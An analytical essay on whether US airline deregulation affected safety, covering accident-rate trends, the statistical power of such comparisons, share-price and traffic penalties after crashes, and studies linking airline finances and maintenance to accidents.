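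Their results for established carriers, in accidents per million departures, were:

| Cause | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seat belt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
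| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Rose's long-run rate of decline, 6.4 percent a year, would account for most of the 54 percent fall in the bottom row. The midpoints of the two periods are eight years apart, and at that rate accidents would have fallen by about 40 percent. The pattern by cause is better evidence. Equipment failures fell more than any other cause, from 28 percent of all accidents to 18 percent.

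Investigators had not yet published causes for nine of the accidents in 1984 and 1985, so Oster and Zorn put them under "other", which slightly understates the rates for the named causes. But established carriers made about 28 million departures in the later period, judging by the published rates, so even if all nine accidents had been equipment failures on those airlines, their rate of equipment-failure accidents would still have fallen by about half.

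A more serious problem is that Oster and Zorn did not separate failures that better maintenance could have prevented from other failures, so more reliable aircraft could have masked a decline in the mechanics' work. Rose describes a study by Kennet that examined maintenance more directly, using the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between visits to the maintenance shop but were no more likely to shut down. This change in maintenance may simply have been more efficient, although 42 engines are a small sample for detecting a slight rise in a rare event.

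### How small an effect could anyone have detected?

If deregulation raised the true accident rate by 10 percent and nothing else changed, how many accidents would a researcher need to see to detect the increase?

Counts of rare events vary by chance by roughly their square root, so a period in which one expects 100 accidents may easily have 90 or 110. Take two periods with the same number of flights, and let n be the expected number of accidents in the first. If the true rate rises by a fraction d, the second period will have about dn more. The chance variation in the difference between the two counts is the square root of n(2 + d). By the usual standard, a test should have no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the chance variation, which gives

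n = 7.84 × (2 + d) / d²

Detecting a 10 percent rise would require about 1,650 accidents in the first period and 1,810 in the second.

US airlines have had nothing like that many. NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008* gives about 8 million departures a year in the early 1990s and about 3 accidents per million departures, which makes 24 accidents a year. Fatal accidents averaged about 0.34 per million departures over the two decades in the table, or 2.7 a year at the same volume of traffic. At those rates, a researcher would need the following:

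| Rise in the true rate | Accidents needed in the first period | Years needed on each side, counting all accidents | Years needed on each side, counting fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,646 | 69 | 605 |
| 25% | 282 | 12 | 104 |
| 50% | 78 | 3 | 29 |
| 100% | 24 | 1 | 9 |

Sixty-nine years on each side of 1978 would run from 1909 to 2047. The task is even harder in practice because the researcher also has to estimate the trend and because aircraft change over 69 years.

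Rose argued that total accidents allow a "reasonably powerful" test and conceded that fatal accidents are less reliable. She is right about large effects. With the eight or nine years of data she had after deregulation, the test would probably have detected a rise of about a third, and almost certainly a doubling. Finding no effect therefore means that deregulation did not cause a large rise in accidents in its first decade, but it does not rule out a small rise or a small improvement.

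A small rise in deaths may be the realistic possibility. Savage estimated from other kinds of evidence that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year, at a time when about 110 passengers died in an average year. An increase of about a tenth is too small for the accident trends to confirm or rule out. The gap left by the plateau in accidents per departure is large enough to see, but its cause is hard to determine.

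### The second decline

The NTSB table covers the years after Savage's data end, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that figures from before and after 1997 are hard to compare because a rule change that year brought most commuter aircraft under Part 121. The rates below, per million departures, exclude intentional acts such as the hijackings of September 2001, following the practice that NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* (2026) describes.

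| Years | Accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1996 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 1997–2003 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| 2004–2008 | 2.9 | 0.18 |

Accidents became more frequent in the late 1990s and then returned to about their earlier level, so the plateau that Savage found lasted about 25 years. The rule change that added small aircraft cannot explain all of the rise, because the accident rate had already jumped in 1995 and 1996. The fatal accident rate, however, fell by about 60 percent, even though the small aircraft had a worse safety record and should have pushed it up.

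Longer periods show the same split between fatal accidents and all accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) puts the fatal accident rate for 2001 to 2017 at one per 16.3 million flight hours, about a fifth of the rate for 1983 to 2000. By its count, fatal accidents fell from 71 in the earlier period to 23 in the later one, while total accidents hardly changed, from 569 to 564. Cook points out in *NTSB*, an article on the same figures, that every year of the earlier period had a fatal accident, while seven years of the later one had none.

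The decline in deaths was worldwide. In *Airline safety* (2024), which MIT News' *Study* summarizes, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated passengers' risk of death each time they boarded an aircraft:

| Years | Deaths per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
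| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding has halved about once a decade. In the group of countries that includes the United States, it was about 1 in 80 million by 2018–2022. Progress was slowest between 1978–1987 and 1988–1997, when the worldwide risk fell by only 42 percent. US accident rates were flat in the same years. A worldwide slowdown fits Savage's idea of a technological standstill better than it fits an effect of the American law. This is only a rough check, though, because American flights are a large share of the world total and several other countries deregulated their airlines during those years.

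Barnett suggests that thorough training, the work of the FAA and the NTSB, and better equipment such as collision avoidance systems all contributed to the long decline. Airbus gives a similar list and adds a strong safety culture. These explanations are plausible, but Barnett and Reig Torra mainly aimed to measure the decline and did not determine how much each factor contributed.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

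The airlines' international trade association, IATA (2025), reported that North American airlines had a fatality risk of zero from 2020 through 2024. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, 321 people died in US civil aviation in 2024, none of them in an accident involving a scheduled airline. But there was a narrow escape that January, when a panel covering an unused door opening tore off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight with 177 people aboard. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that four critical bolts were already missing when the airline received the aircraft, so the mistake that caused the accident was the manufacturer's.

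The run of years without deaths ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. Later that year, a cargo jet crashed on takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the fatality risk for North American airlines in 2025 at 0.21 per million flights, compared with an average of 0.04 for 2021 to 2025. This figure includes cargo flights, so the risk to passengers rose by less. The region's accident rate was 1.68 per million flights, above the five-year average of 1.33.

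One bad year is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous. At one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours, an industry that flies 19 million hours a year would have two or more fatal accidents in about one year out of three. The chance was probably lower by 2025, because most of the years without a fatal accident came toward the end of the 2001–2017 period. Worldwide, IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, including the bad year, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

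Several of the crashes that made news in 2026 were outside passenger airline service. Associated Press' *A look at recent deadly aviation accidents in the US* (2026) covers three crashes within days of each other in June that killed 21 people in a business jet, an Air Force bomber and a plane carrying skydivers. Carter (2026) reports in *NTSB chief details 'utter devastation' in deadly Amazon Air crash* that a plane went through the airport fence at Miami in September and hit a vehicle outside. Figures for Part 121 carriers also leave out the smallest commuter aircraft. ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026) describes a 2025 commuter plane crash off Alaska that killed all ten people aboard.

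In November 2026, the writer James Fallows asked in The New York Times Magazine whether air travel was getting less safe. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Fallows accepted that the statistics were good but thought the foundations of the safety record might be cracking. The NTSB publicly criticized the article, which was unusual, and called aviation "incredibly safe". Nance and the Aviation Safety Commission had much the same disagreement in the 1980s. Fatal airline accidents are now even rarer, so the death record would take even longer to show whether Fallows is right.

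### What the second decline does to each view

The second decline is the strongest evidence against critics who thought that competition must erode safety. Airlines remained free to set fares and choose routes throughout, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight hour fell by about four-fifths between 1983–2000 and 2001–2017. The critics' best remaining evidence is the plateau before that decline. They can argue that airlines or the FAA could have adopted the improvements made since the late 1990s much sooner, and that people died in the meantime. To connect those deaths to deregulation, they would need to identify a known safety improvement that airlines delayed because competition had left them short of money.

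Defenders of deregulation can now say that open competition is compatible with a level of safety nobody had reached in 1978. They have less reason to credit competition for it, since risk fell worldwide, including in countries with very different rules about fares and routes.

Most lists of the decline's causes include both the FAA and the NTSB, which seems to support the view that safety depends on the regulator, but they also include new equipment. Moses and Savage's formula for safety has no separate term for technology, so using it to explain the past 25 years might credit inspectors with improvements that engineers made. Comparing airlines in the same year avoids much of this problem, because they can all buy the same technology and all answer to the same regulator.

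## Whether the market punishes unsafe airlines

The defenders' case depends partly on whether crashes are expensive for the airlines that have them. If they are, competition itself protects passengers, because careless airlines lose business to careful ones. Otherwise, an airline that has to cut fares has a reason to cut maintenance too.

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the airline's side of this in one formula for a typical flight:

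expected safety cost = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Each further gain in safety costs more than the last, so an airline that considers only its own costs will add precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. If a precaution reduces the chance of a crash by 1 in 10 million per flight, it is worth $10 a flight to an airline that would lose $100 million in a crash, and $1 a flight to an airline that would lose $10 million.

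An airline pays for only a small part of the damage a crash does, because insurers pay for most of it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an airline's liability cover applies in full to every takeoff, with no limit on the number of crashes in a policy year. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, point out that airlines cannot insure against passengers staying away. Any market penalty therefore has to come mainly from lost business and higher premiums after a crash.

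### What a crash costs an airline's owners

Economists usually measure the penalty with an event study. They use earlier trading days to estimate how an airline's shares normally move with the stock market, and then compare the actual return after a crash with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the return on the airline's shares, M is the return on the market, and α and β describe their usual relationship. If the shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market (β = 1.5, α = 0) and the market falls by 1 percent, the expected fall in the shares is 1.5 percent. If they fall by 4 percent, the abnormal return is −2.5 percent. The method is useful because a share price reflects the earnings investors expect from the company, so it should include future losses as well as immediate ones.

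Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. Rose reports that after the 62 with passengers aboard, the airline lost an average of 1.3 percent of its share value on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

They also compared each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic they would have predicted without one. They found virtually no loss after crashes between 1960 and 1977. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the loss over four months added up to 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, most of it in the first two months.

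This gives the defenders weak support. Passengers seem to have started punishing airlines only once deregulation gave them more airlines to choose from, but the estimates rest on only 13 accidents and are at best on the edge of statistical significance. They also don't clearly show other airlines gaining the lost passengers. Rose also notes that the implied revenue loss averaged over $100 million, far more than the fall in share value, and that the airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest. Either investors misjudged the damage or the estimates of lost traffic are too high.

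A market penalty would protect passengers best if it fell on airlines that were at fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared 34 accidents caused by pilot error with 22 for which the airline was not to blame. After the pilot-error accidents, the airlines' shares fell by about 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the others, shares fell by about half as much, a drop that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are at fault. Rose is more cautious, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

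Premiums usually follow the industry's record, as Moses and Savage say, but Mitchell and Maloney found that insurers also charge an individual airline more after a crash that was its fault. Over the next five years, the airline's extra liability premiums came to about 90 percent of one year's premium before the crash. Including higher premiums for insuring the aircraft themselves, the total increase was worth about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in the airline's share value.

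Fear among investors may explain some of the fall in share prices. Kaplanski and Levy, cited in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, found that an aviation disaster reduced the stock market's value by more than $60 billion on average, although the actual loss was no more than $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to investors using the shares for short-term trading. They concluded that the resulting cost gave airlines no direct motive to be safer.

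### The two DC-10 crashes

The best evidence of a heavy penalty concerns an aircraft maker. On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago and killed 273 people. The FAA then withdrew the DC-10's certificate, which grounded every DC-10 in the country. Rose's review gives the fall in share values after each event:

| | After the crash | After the FAA's grounding |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas, maker of the DC-10 | 10% in four days | a further 10% |
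| American Airlines | about 2%, not statistically significant | 5.3% |
| Other airlines with many DC-10s | about 2%, not statistically significant | 2.9% |
| Airlines without DC-10s | no effect | no effect |

McDonnell Douglas's first loss, about $100 million, was much larger than the direct cost of the crash. The economist Andrew Chalk took this as evidence that market forces can compel manufacturers to invest in safety even when passengers know nothing about engineering. The argument is somewhat plausible because a manufacturer's customers are airlines, which know a great deal about aircraft.

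Rose objects that investors may have been reacting to the FAA. A grounding costs airlines money every day, and the FAA could have made McDonnell Douglas redesign the aircraft before selling any more. The table supports her explanation for the airlines, whose shares fell clearly only after the grounding. It supports her less clearly for McDonnell Douglas, whose shares had already fallen 10 percent by then, though investors could have guessed that the FAA would step in. Passengers avoiding the DC-10 don't seem to have caused the fall in share prices. Barnett and Lofaso compared 18 routes six months before and six months after the crash and found no systematic move away from the aircraft.

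The size of the manufacturer's loss is also uncertain. Some of it reversed when investigators began to suspect poor maintenance instead of poor design. Chalk estimated the net loss at 14 to 22 percent, depending on the end date. When Gordon Karels tried to reproduce this, his estimates ranged from a 1 percent gain to a 21 percent loss, and none were statistically significant.

Ten years later a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system. This time the FAA did not ground the fleet. McDonnell Douglas shares fell 0.9 percent the next day, while the market fell 0.7 percent, and they rose over the following week. The shares had dropped nearly 7 percent on the day of the crash, but trading closed before it happened, and the company's announcement of unexpectedly large losses probably caused the drop.

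In the first two weeks after the 1989 crash, a third of the people booking on 14 routes who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 percent of normal. Chalk also studied 19 crashes in which the aircraft may have been at fault and found that manufacturers lost about 4 percent of their value on average. But he found no significant effect for Boeing or Lockheed, and the 1979 crash probably accounts for much of the average.

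### Why airlines seldom compete on safety

In theory, airlines should compete openly on safety. In Savage's model, two airlines serve one route. If both offer the same safety, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one offers more safety at a higher fare, cautious passengers choose it, thrifty ones choose its rival, and both airlines make a profit. Yet mainstream airlines in the same part of the world usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they hardly ever mention a rival's record in their advertising.

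Savage's main explanation, which the critics also gave, is that passengers cannot see how safe an airline is. Even professionals don't know exactly how much safety a given amount of training or maintenance produces. Bad service is an unreliable sign of poor safety. In the 1990s, service complaints were unrelated to safety at nine large US airlines, although regional airlines with more complaints did have more safety incidents.

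Crashes are public, but passengers can learn little about an airline's safety from a single crash. Suppose one airline in ten is careless and twice as likely to crash as the others, and all ten fly equally often. When one of the ten crashes, the chance that it is the careless one rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. That makes the airline's estimated crash risk about 7 percent higher than before, which gives passengers little reason to change a booking. Many crashes also have such unusual causes that it is unclear how much the airline is to blame.

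Rose recognized that this is a problem for all the event studies, because they cannot distinguish between two explanations for a small share-price reaction to a crash. Passengers might never punish carelessness, or they might rightly treat most crashes as bad luck but desert an airline they knew to be careless. In the second case, the threat of losing passengers could be keeping airlines careful even if no one ever sees it carried out.

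An airline that is safer than its rivals also has trouble advertising it. Mentioning a lower crash rate reminds people that aircraft crash, which may reduce demand for every airline. Savage notes that airlines hint at safety instead, for example by praising the experience of their mechanics. People are unusually sensitive about the risk of flying. In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, participants dreaded commercial flying more than any other, including handguns and motorcycles.

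That dread gives airlines a strong common interest in safety, but it weakens the penalty on any one of them, because careful airlines share the losses when a careless one has a large crash. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline that crashed lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost 5 percent of theirs. Akyildirim and colleagues cite similar evidence from share prices, which fall at rival airlines after crashes with many deaths but rise a little after small ones.

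In economic theory, if passengers could not tell airlines apart at all, every airline would eventually fall to the cheapest level of safety. Savage thinks this has not happened, partly because passengers can recognize a "notorious" airline even if they cannot rank the ordinary ones. ValuJet, which lost much of its business after its 1996 crash, is an obvious candidate. Savage says researchers have yet to work out how an airline becomes notorious, and whether it takes one crash or several.

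### Whether the penalties have grown

Recent research gives little sign that the market punishes airlines more heavily for fatal crashes than it did in 1985, even though news now travels faster and such crashes are rarer and so more shocking.

Akyildirim and colleagues examined 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019 involving publicly traded airlines. Share prices fell sharply at first and were more volatile than usual, especially after crashes with many deaths, but the volatility subsided within 60 days and was somewhat lower from 2005 on. Over the six months after an incident, shares in North American, European and African airlines did 6 to 10 percent worse than the market. That loss is much larger than the older studies found, but oil prices and many other things also affect airline shares over six months.

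*Turbulence Ahead?*, a master's thesis by Businskyte (2025), found no statistically significant market reaction on average to accidents worldwide between 2015 and 2025, whether or not anyone died. By contrast, *The “Blowout Effect”* (2025) attributes a loss of nearly 5 percent, or $27 billion, across 19 aviation companies to the panel that tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. Every airline in the study lost value, although none was at fault. Martins, Cró and Moutinho (2025) looked at eight incidents with Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024 and found a significant fall in Boeing's shares. In *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024) cite an average loss of 1.64 percent for engine makers, which seem to lose value even when the engine had nothing to do with the accident.

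The collision near Washington in January 2025 is the best recent American test. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) reports that American's shares were down 2.5 percent the next day and 4.5 percent after four days, without adjusting for market movements. They had fallen 9 percent after a disappointing profit forecast on January 23. AirlineGeeks' *American Sees $200 Million Revenue Hit From January Crash* (2025) reports the chief executive's estimate that the crash reduced revenue by $200 million. American took in $12.6 billion that quarter (American Airlines 2025), so the estimated loss was about 5 percent of an average month's revenue, less than half of what Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated for the early 1980s. Passengers may have been lenient because the other aircraft was an Army helicopter.

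Two foreign airlines did much worse. Jeju Air, a South Korean low-cost carrier, had its first fatal crash in December 2024, which killed 179 people. Its shares fell by as much as 15.7 percent on the next trading day, according to Marianas Variety's *Jeju Air shares plummet to record low after deadly plane crash* (2024). Four days after the crash, it carried 37 percent fewer passengers than on the day of the crash, while rival low-cost carriers were down by only about 5 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Passengers Plunge 37% Following Muan Airport Disaster Impact*. By March, after cutting fares, it was again the country's largest low-cost carrier. BizHankook (2026) reports that its revenue fell by 18 percent in 2025 and it went from a profit to a loss, but it had deliberately flown less to improve safety, and the exchange rate had raised its costs.

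After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, the airline's bookings fell by up to 20 percent and its fares on key routes by 8 to 15 percent, according to Telangana Today's *Air India bookings down 20 per cent* (2025). Business Today's *Air India reports Rs26,765 cr loss, biggest since Tata Group takeover* (2026) put the airline's loss for the financial year at about $2.8 billion. Closed airspace contributed to that loss, so it is not known how much of it came from the crash.

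These losses are large compared with the American ones, but they may not be new. In the 1980s and 1990s, Taiwanese airlines lost the equivalent of about half a month's traffic per crash, several times the American estimate for the same period. The loss per crash seems to vary more between countries than between decades.

### What the market would do without inspectors

Savage's formula gives a rough estimate of how much these penalties would lead an airline to spend on safety. Suppose a precaution removes a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that would kill all 100 passengers on a flight. At $4 million per life, the passengers would together pay $40 for it. An airline whose owners expect to lose $12 million in a crash would pay $1.20. Even if the owners expected to lose $100 million, the airline would pay only $10, so it would turn down a $20 precaution that the passengers would be willing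 to buy. Borenstein and Zimmerman reached the same conclusion from their own figures, finding that the loss to shareholders is quite small next to the total cost of the accident to society.

The $12 million average includes crashes nobody blamed on the airline, so a clearly negligent airline might lose far more. But the loss would come only after people had died, perhaps years after the airline began to skimp on maintenance. Inspectors can find a neglected repair before a crash. When they publish their findings or ground an aircraft, they also give passengers and investors information that the market could not have produced. Market discipline is therefore useful alongside inspection but a poor replacement for it. Moses and Savage cite economic theory that favors combining safety rules to prevent accidents with legal liability to make companies pay for those that happen.

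Even a heavy financial penalty for a crash deters only owners who expect to pay it. Savage describes how an airline close to bankruptcy might spend less on preventing accidents because its creditors would bear the cost of a crash, or because it hopes the savings will keep it flying until business improves.

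## Whether financial pressure makes an airline less safe

Nance's argument depends on poor airlines being more dangerous than rich ones. Economists have tested this against accident records since the 1980s. The best-known study found a small effect of finances on safety at small and mid-size airlines and none at the largest, but later studies disagree with it and with each other.

### Why a struggling airline might take more risks

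One reason financial pressure might make an airline less safe is limited liability, under which owners can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a crash would cost an airline $100 million but its shares are worth only $10 million, creditors bear the other $90 million, and the owners have only a tenth as much incentive to pay for a precaution.

A shortage of cash may also make an airline less safe. Training and maintenance cost money now but bring benefits over years, and an airline in trouble may be unable to borrow for them, since a lender can't repossess a pilot's training as it can an aircraft. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) draws on finance research suggesting that companies in debt underinvest most in things their lenders cannot easily monitor, such as quality.

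A good reputation is also worth less to an airline that may not survive. The economists Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman described how a company short of money can cut quality and keep charging the old price until its customers notice. Doing this would hurt an airline that expects to be selling tickets in ten years, but it might not hurt one that is struggling to meet next month's payroll.

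These arguments are strongest for an airline close to bankruptcy. According to Savage, the economist Devra Golbe showed that theory gives no definite answer on whether worsening finances make an airline less safe when it is in no danger of failing.

Profits are also an awkward measure of financial health, because safety spending reduces them. An airline that skips training makes more money that year, so it can look healthier than a more careful airline. Groff adds that a busy airline may earn more because it flies more, which also exposes it to more accidents. An airline in financial trouble may also park its oldest aircraft. Any of these could hide the effect of financial pressure in the data or even make it appear reversed.

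### Rose's study of 35 airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large scheduled airlines between 1957 and 1986. Not all of them existed throughout, so the data cover 726 airline-years, with an average of 1.35 accidents in each. Rose fitted this equation:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. The other factors were the average length of the airline's flights, its accumulated experience, the share of its flights that were international, whether it was based in Alaska, and the year. Alaskan airlines, for example, had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere.

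Rose estimated b at −0.97, so an airline whose margin was 5 percentage points higher would have about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year, because exp(−0.97 × 0.05) is about 0.95. Rose put the reduction in fatal accidents at over 15 percent, but that figure is much less certain because the data included only about 120 fatal accidents. Even the estimate for all accidents, with a standard error of 0.54, falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

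The effect on all accidents is also small. Accidents per departure were falling by 6.4 percent a year over roughly the same period, which is more than the reduction from an extra 5 points of margin.

Good management could make an airline both profitable and safe, so Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated. An airline tended to have fewer accidents after its more profitable years than after its less profitable ones. Differences in management between airlines cannot explain this pattern, though a change of managers within an airline could.

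Rose then divided the airlines by size. Small airlines made fewer than 75,000 flights a year, and large ones made more than 225,000. The table, calculated from Rose's coefficients, gives the change that goes with a margin 5 points higher:

| | Small (15 airlines) | Mid-size (14) | Large (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, comparing all airlines | −10% | −2% | +1% |
| Accidents, comparing each airline with its own average | −13% | −9% | −3% |
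| Reported incidents, 1981–86 | −19% | −13% | +4% |

For the six large airlines (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir), which carried a large share of the country's passengers, neither accident figure is distinguishable from zero. Rose suggests that these airlines could borrow more easily in bad times, or that the FAA supervised them more closely.

The accident data are too sparse to rule out that the three groups were really alike. The incident data, from 26 airlines, do rule this out, but airlines report many incidents themselves. If airlines in financial trouble report fewer of their incidents, the real link at small and mid-size airlines is stronger than the table indicates. Careful reporting by prosperous airlines might also explain why large airlines with better margins had more recorded incidents.

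### Golbe's null result and Savage's objection

Golbe had earlier compared profits and accidents at 11 large domestic airlines before deregulation and found no significant relationship. If anything, more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents. These results are mostly consistent with Rose's, which also showed no relationship at the largest airlines. Rose thought Golbe's sample was too small to reveal much.

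Savage raised a more serious problem, which is that about three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when bankruptcies were rare. The pattern could reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy the safer new jets sooner. In that case, money would still have improved safety, but the pattern would be little evidence of whether airlines under price competition skimp on repairs.

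When Rose split the data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation, the link between financial pressure and safety had the same sign in both periods, though the margin of error doubled. The incident data all come from after 1978. William Evans studied 105 airlines between 1970 and 1987 and got nearly the same estimate as Rose, with less precision.

Savage took the estimate seriously enough to turn it into deaths. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 960,000 flights a year. If their accident rate was 14.8 percent higher, as Rose's figures imply for an airline with very poor margins, and the average was 17.7 deaths per million flights, then:

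0.96 × 17.7 × 0.148 ≈ 2.5 extra deaths a year

Savage used Rose's estimate for all accidents. The same calculation with the estimate for fatal accidents gives about 11 extra deaths. The range is wide because nobody knows precisely how much an airline's weak finances raise the risk of a fatal crash.

Rose recommended that the FAA consider the pattern when deciding where to send its inspectors, but did not present the result as a case against deregulation. Making that case would also require knowing how far deregulation reduced airline profits, and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before it.

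### Later studies

Studies since 1990 have used more airlines and better statistics but haven't settled the question. Groff describes a 2004 study by Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal, who used bond ratings instead of profits because ratings reflect what investors expect. A one-letter difference in rating was associated with a difference of about 10 percent in the risk of an accident or incident. Only the largest airlines issue bonds, so this is a rare sign of an effect among large airlines, where Rose found none.

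Reviewers disagree about how profitability related to accidents in an earlier study by Georges Dionne and colleagues. Groff reports that small Canadian airlines had more accidents when they were more profitable, while Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that they had fewer. Both report that airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents.

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, found that accident risk was highest at airlines performing very close to their profit targets. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident became 7 percent less likely. According to the university, the study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, with 915 accidents. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

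Madsen's explanation is that people take risks, often without realizing it, when a goal is just within reach. A manager has a reason to put off some training if that would meet the year's target, but not if the airline will miss the target by a wide margin anyway. On this account, being short of money does not in itself make an airline less safe. But the target depends on how the airline has done recently, so an airline that loses money every year may be right on target when it loses the usual amount. Madsen's finding therefore does not rule out a higher risk at airlines that are chronically short of money.

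Stamolampros studied monthly data for the whole US airline industry from 1990 to 2014, when there were 1,628 accidents and serious incidents. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more of these events. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded more accidents. Weak evidence, short of statistical significance, suggested that accidents fell when a few airlines held more of the market. This is the only result here that bears directly on competition.

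The fuel result seems too large. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's costs, so a 10 percent price rise would reduce its margin by 2 or 3 percentage points at most. By Rose's estimate, that should cause 2 or 3 percent more accidents, about a third of the increase Stamolampros found. Three months is also very little time for neglected maintenance to cause an accident, and the effect of fuel was not significant at shorter delays. Something else that moves with fuel prices may be involved.

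Stamolampros also tested whether managers' decisions or staff stress caused the extra accidents, using workplace safety violations to measure managers' decisions and 2,718 online reviews by airline employees to measure stress. Only the violations predicted accidents, so Stamolampros attributed the extra accidents to managers' decisions. However, the comparison was uneven because the violations covered 286 months and the reviews only 80. Workplace violations are also an indirect measure of how well an airline maintains its aircraft.

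International studies tend to support Rose. Pedram Fardnia and colleagues (2020) compared 110 airlines in 26 countries between 1990 and 2009 and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. *Flying safe* (2025), by Khadivar and two members of that team, Fardnia and Walker, covered 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. More profitable airlines again had fewer accidents, but when the researchers added information about directors and chief executives, the effect of profit shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Airlines that spent a larger share of their revenue on maintenance had fewer accidents with or without that information.

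Adding the directors also reduced the sample from 2,350 observations to 489, so the effect of profit may have disappeared because most of the airlines were dropped. The maintenance result is more reliable. It suggests that how an airline spends its money matters more for safety than how much it makes, roughly as one would expect if some poor airlines protect their maintenance budgets and others cut them.

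The result that conflicts most with Rose's comes from Pérez-Granja and colleagues, who examined 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018. Using the same kind of equation as Rose, they found that more profitable airlines had more accidents. Their coefficient on profit was +0.97, almost exactly Rose's figure with the sign reversed.

They thought this was misleading because most airlines have no accidents in most quarters, so they fitted a model that treats quarters without accidents separately. In this model, profitable airlines were less likely to have any accident in a quarter but more likely to have several. Only 8 percent of the quarters with an accident had more than one, so the finding about several accidents rests on few cases. They also found that accidents at profitable airlines killed fewer people, but only 11 airlines in the data had any deaths. They found no effect of profit on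 incidents.

Rose's result may apply only to the years before 1986, when a rich airline could buy a much safer aircraft than a poor one could and inspectors had less data for spotting trouble. It may also still hold. An effect of 5 percent is too small to detect reliably with the number of accidents US airlines have had since 1990, so studies of these years could easily disagree by chance.

### From the balance sheet to the hangar

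If financial pressure does cause accidents, it most likely does so through neglected maintenance. Kennet's study of 42 jet engines is the best evidence that airlines can safely do less maintenance. It found that engines went longer between shop visits after deregulation, but shutdowns did not increase. The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is the strongest evidence that cutting maintenance too much can cause accidents.

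Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The pilots lost control because a screw in the tail, which sets the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, had stripped the threads of the nut it turned in. The NTSB blamed excessive wear from a lack of grease. Alaska had greased the part every 500 flight hours in 1987, but by 1996 it did so only every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours. It had also lengthened the time between the checks that would have revealed the wear. The NTSB listed both changes, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing causes.

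If an engine fails because its maintenance interval was too long, a jet can fly on its other engine, but the Alaska MD-83 had no backup for the stripped nut, a design flaw that the NTSB also criticized. Kennet's average over 42 engines doesn't show whether airlines lengthened an interval they shouldn't have on some other part.

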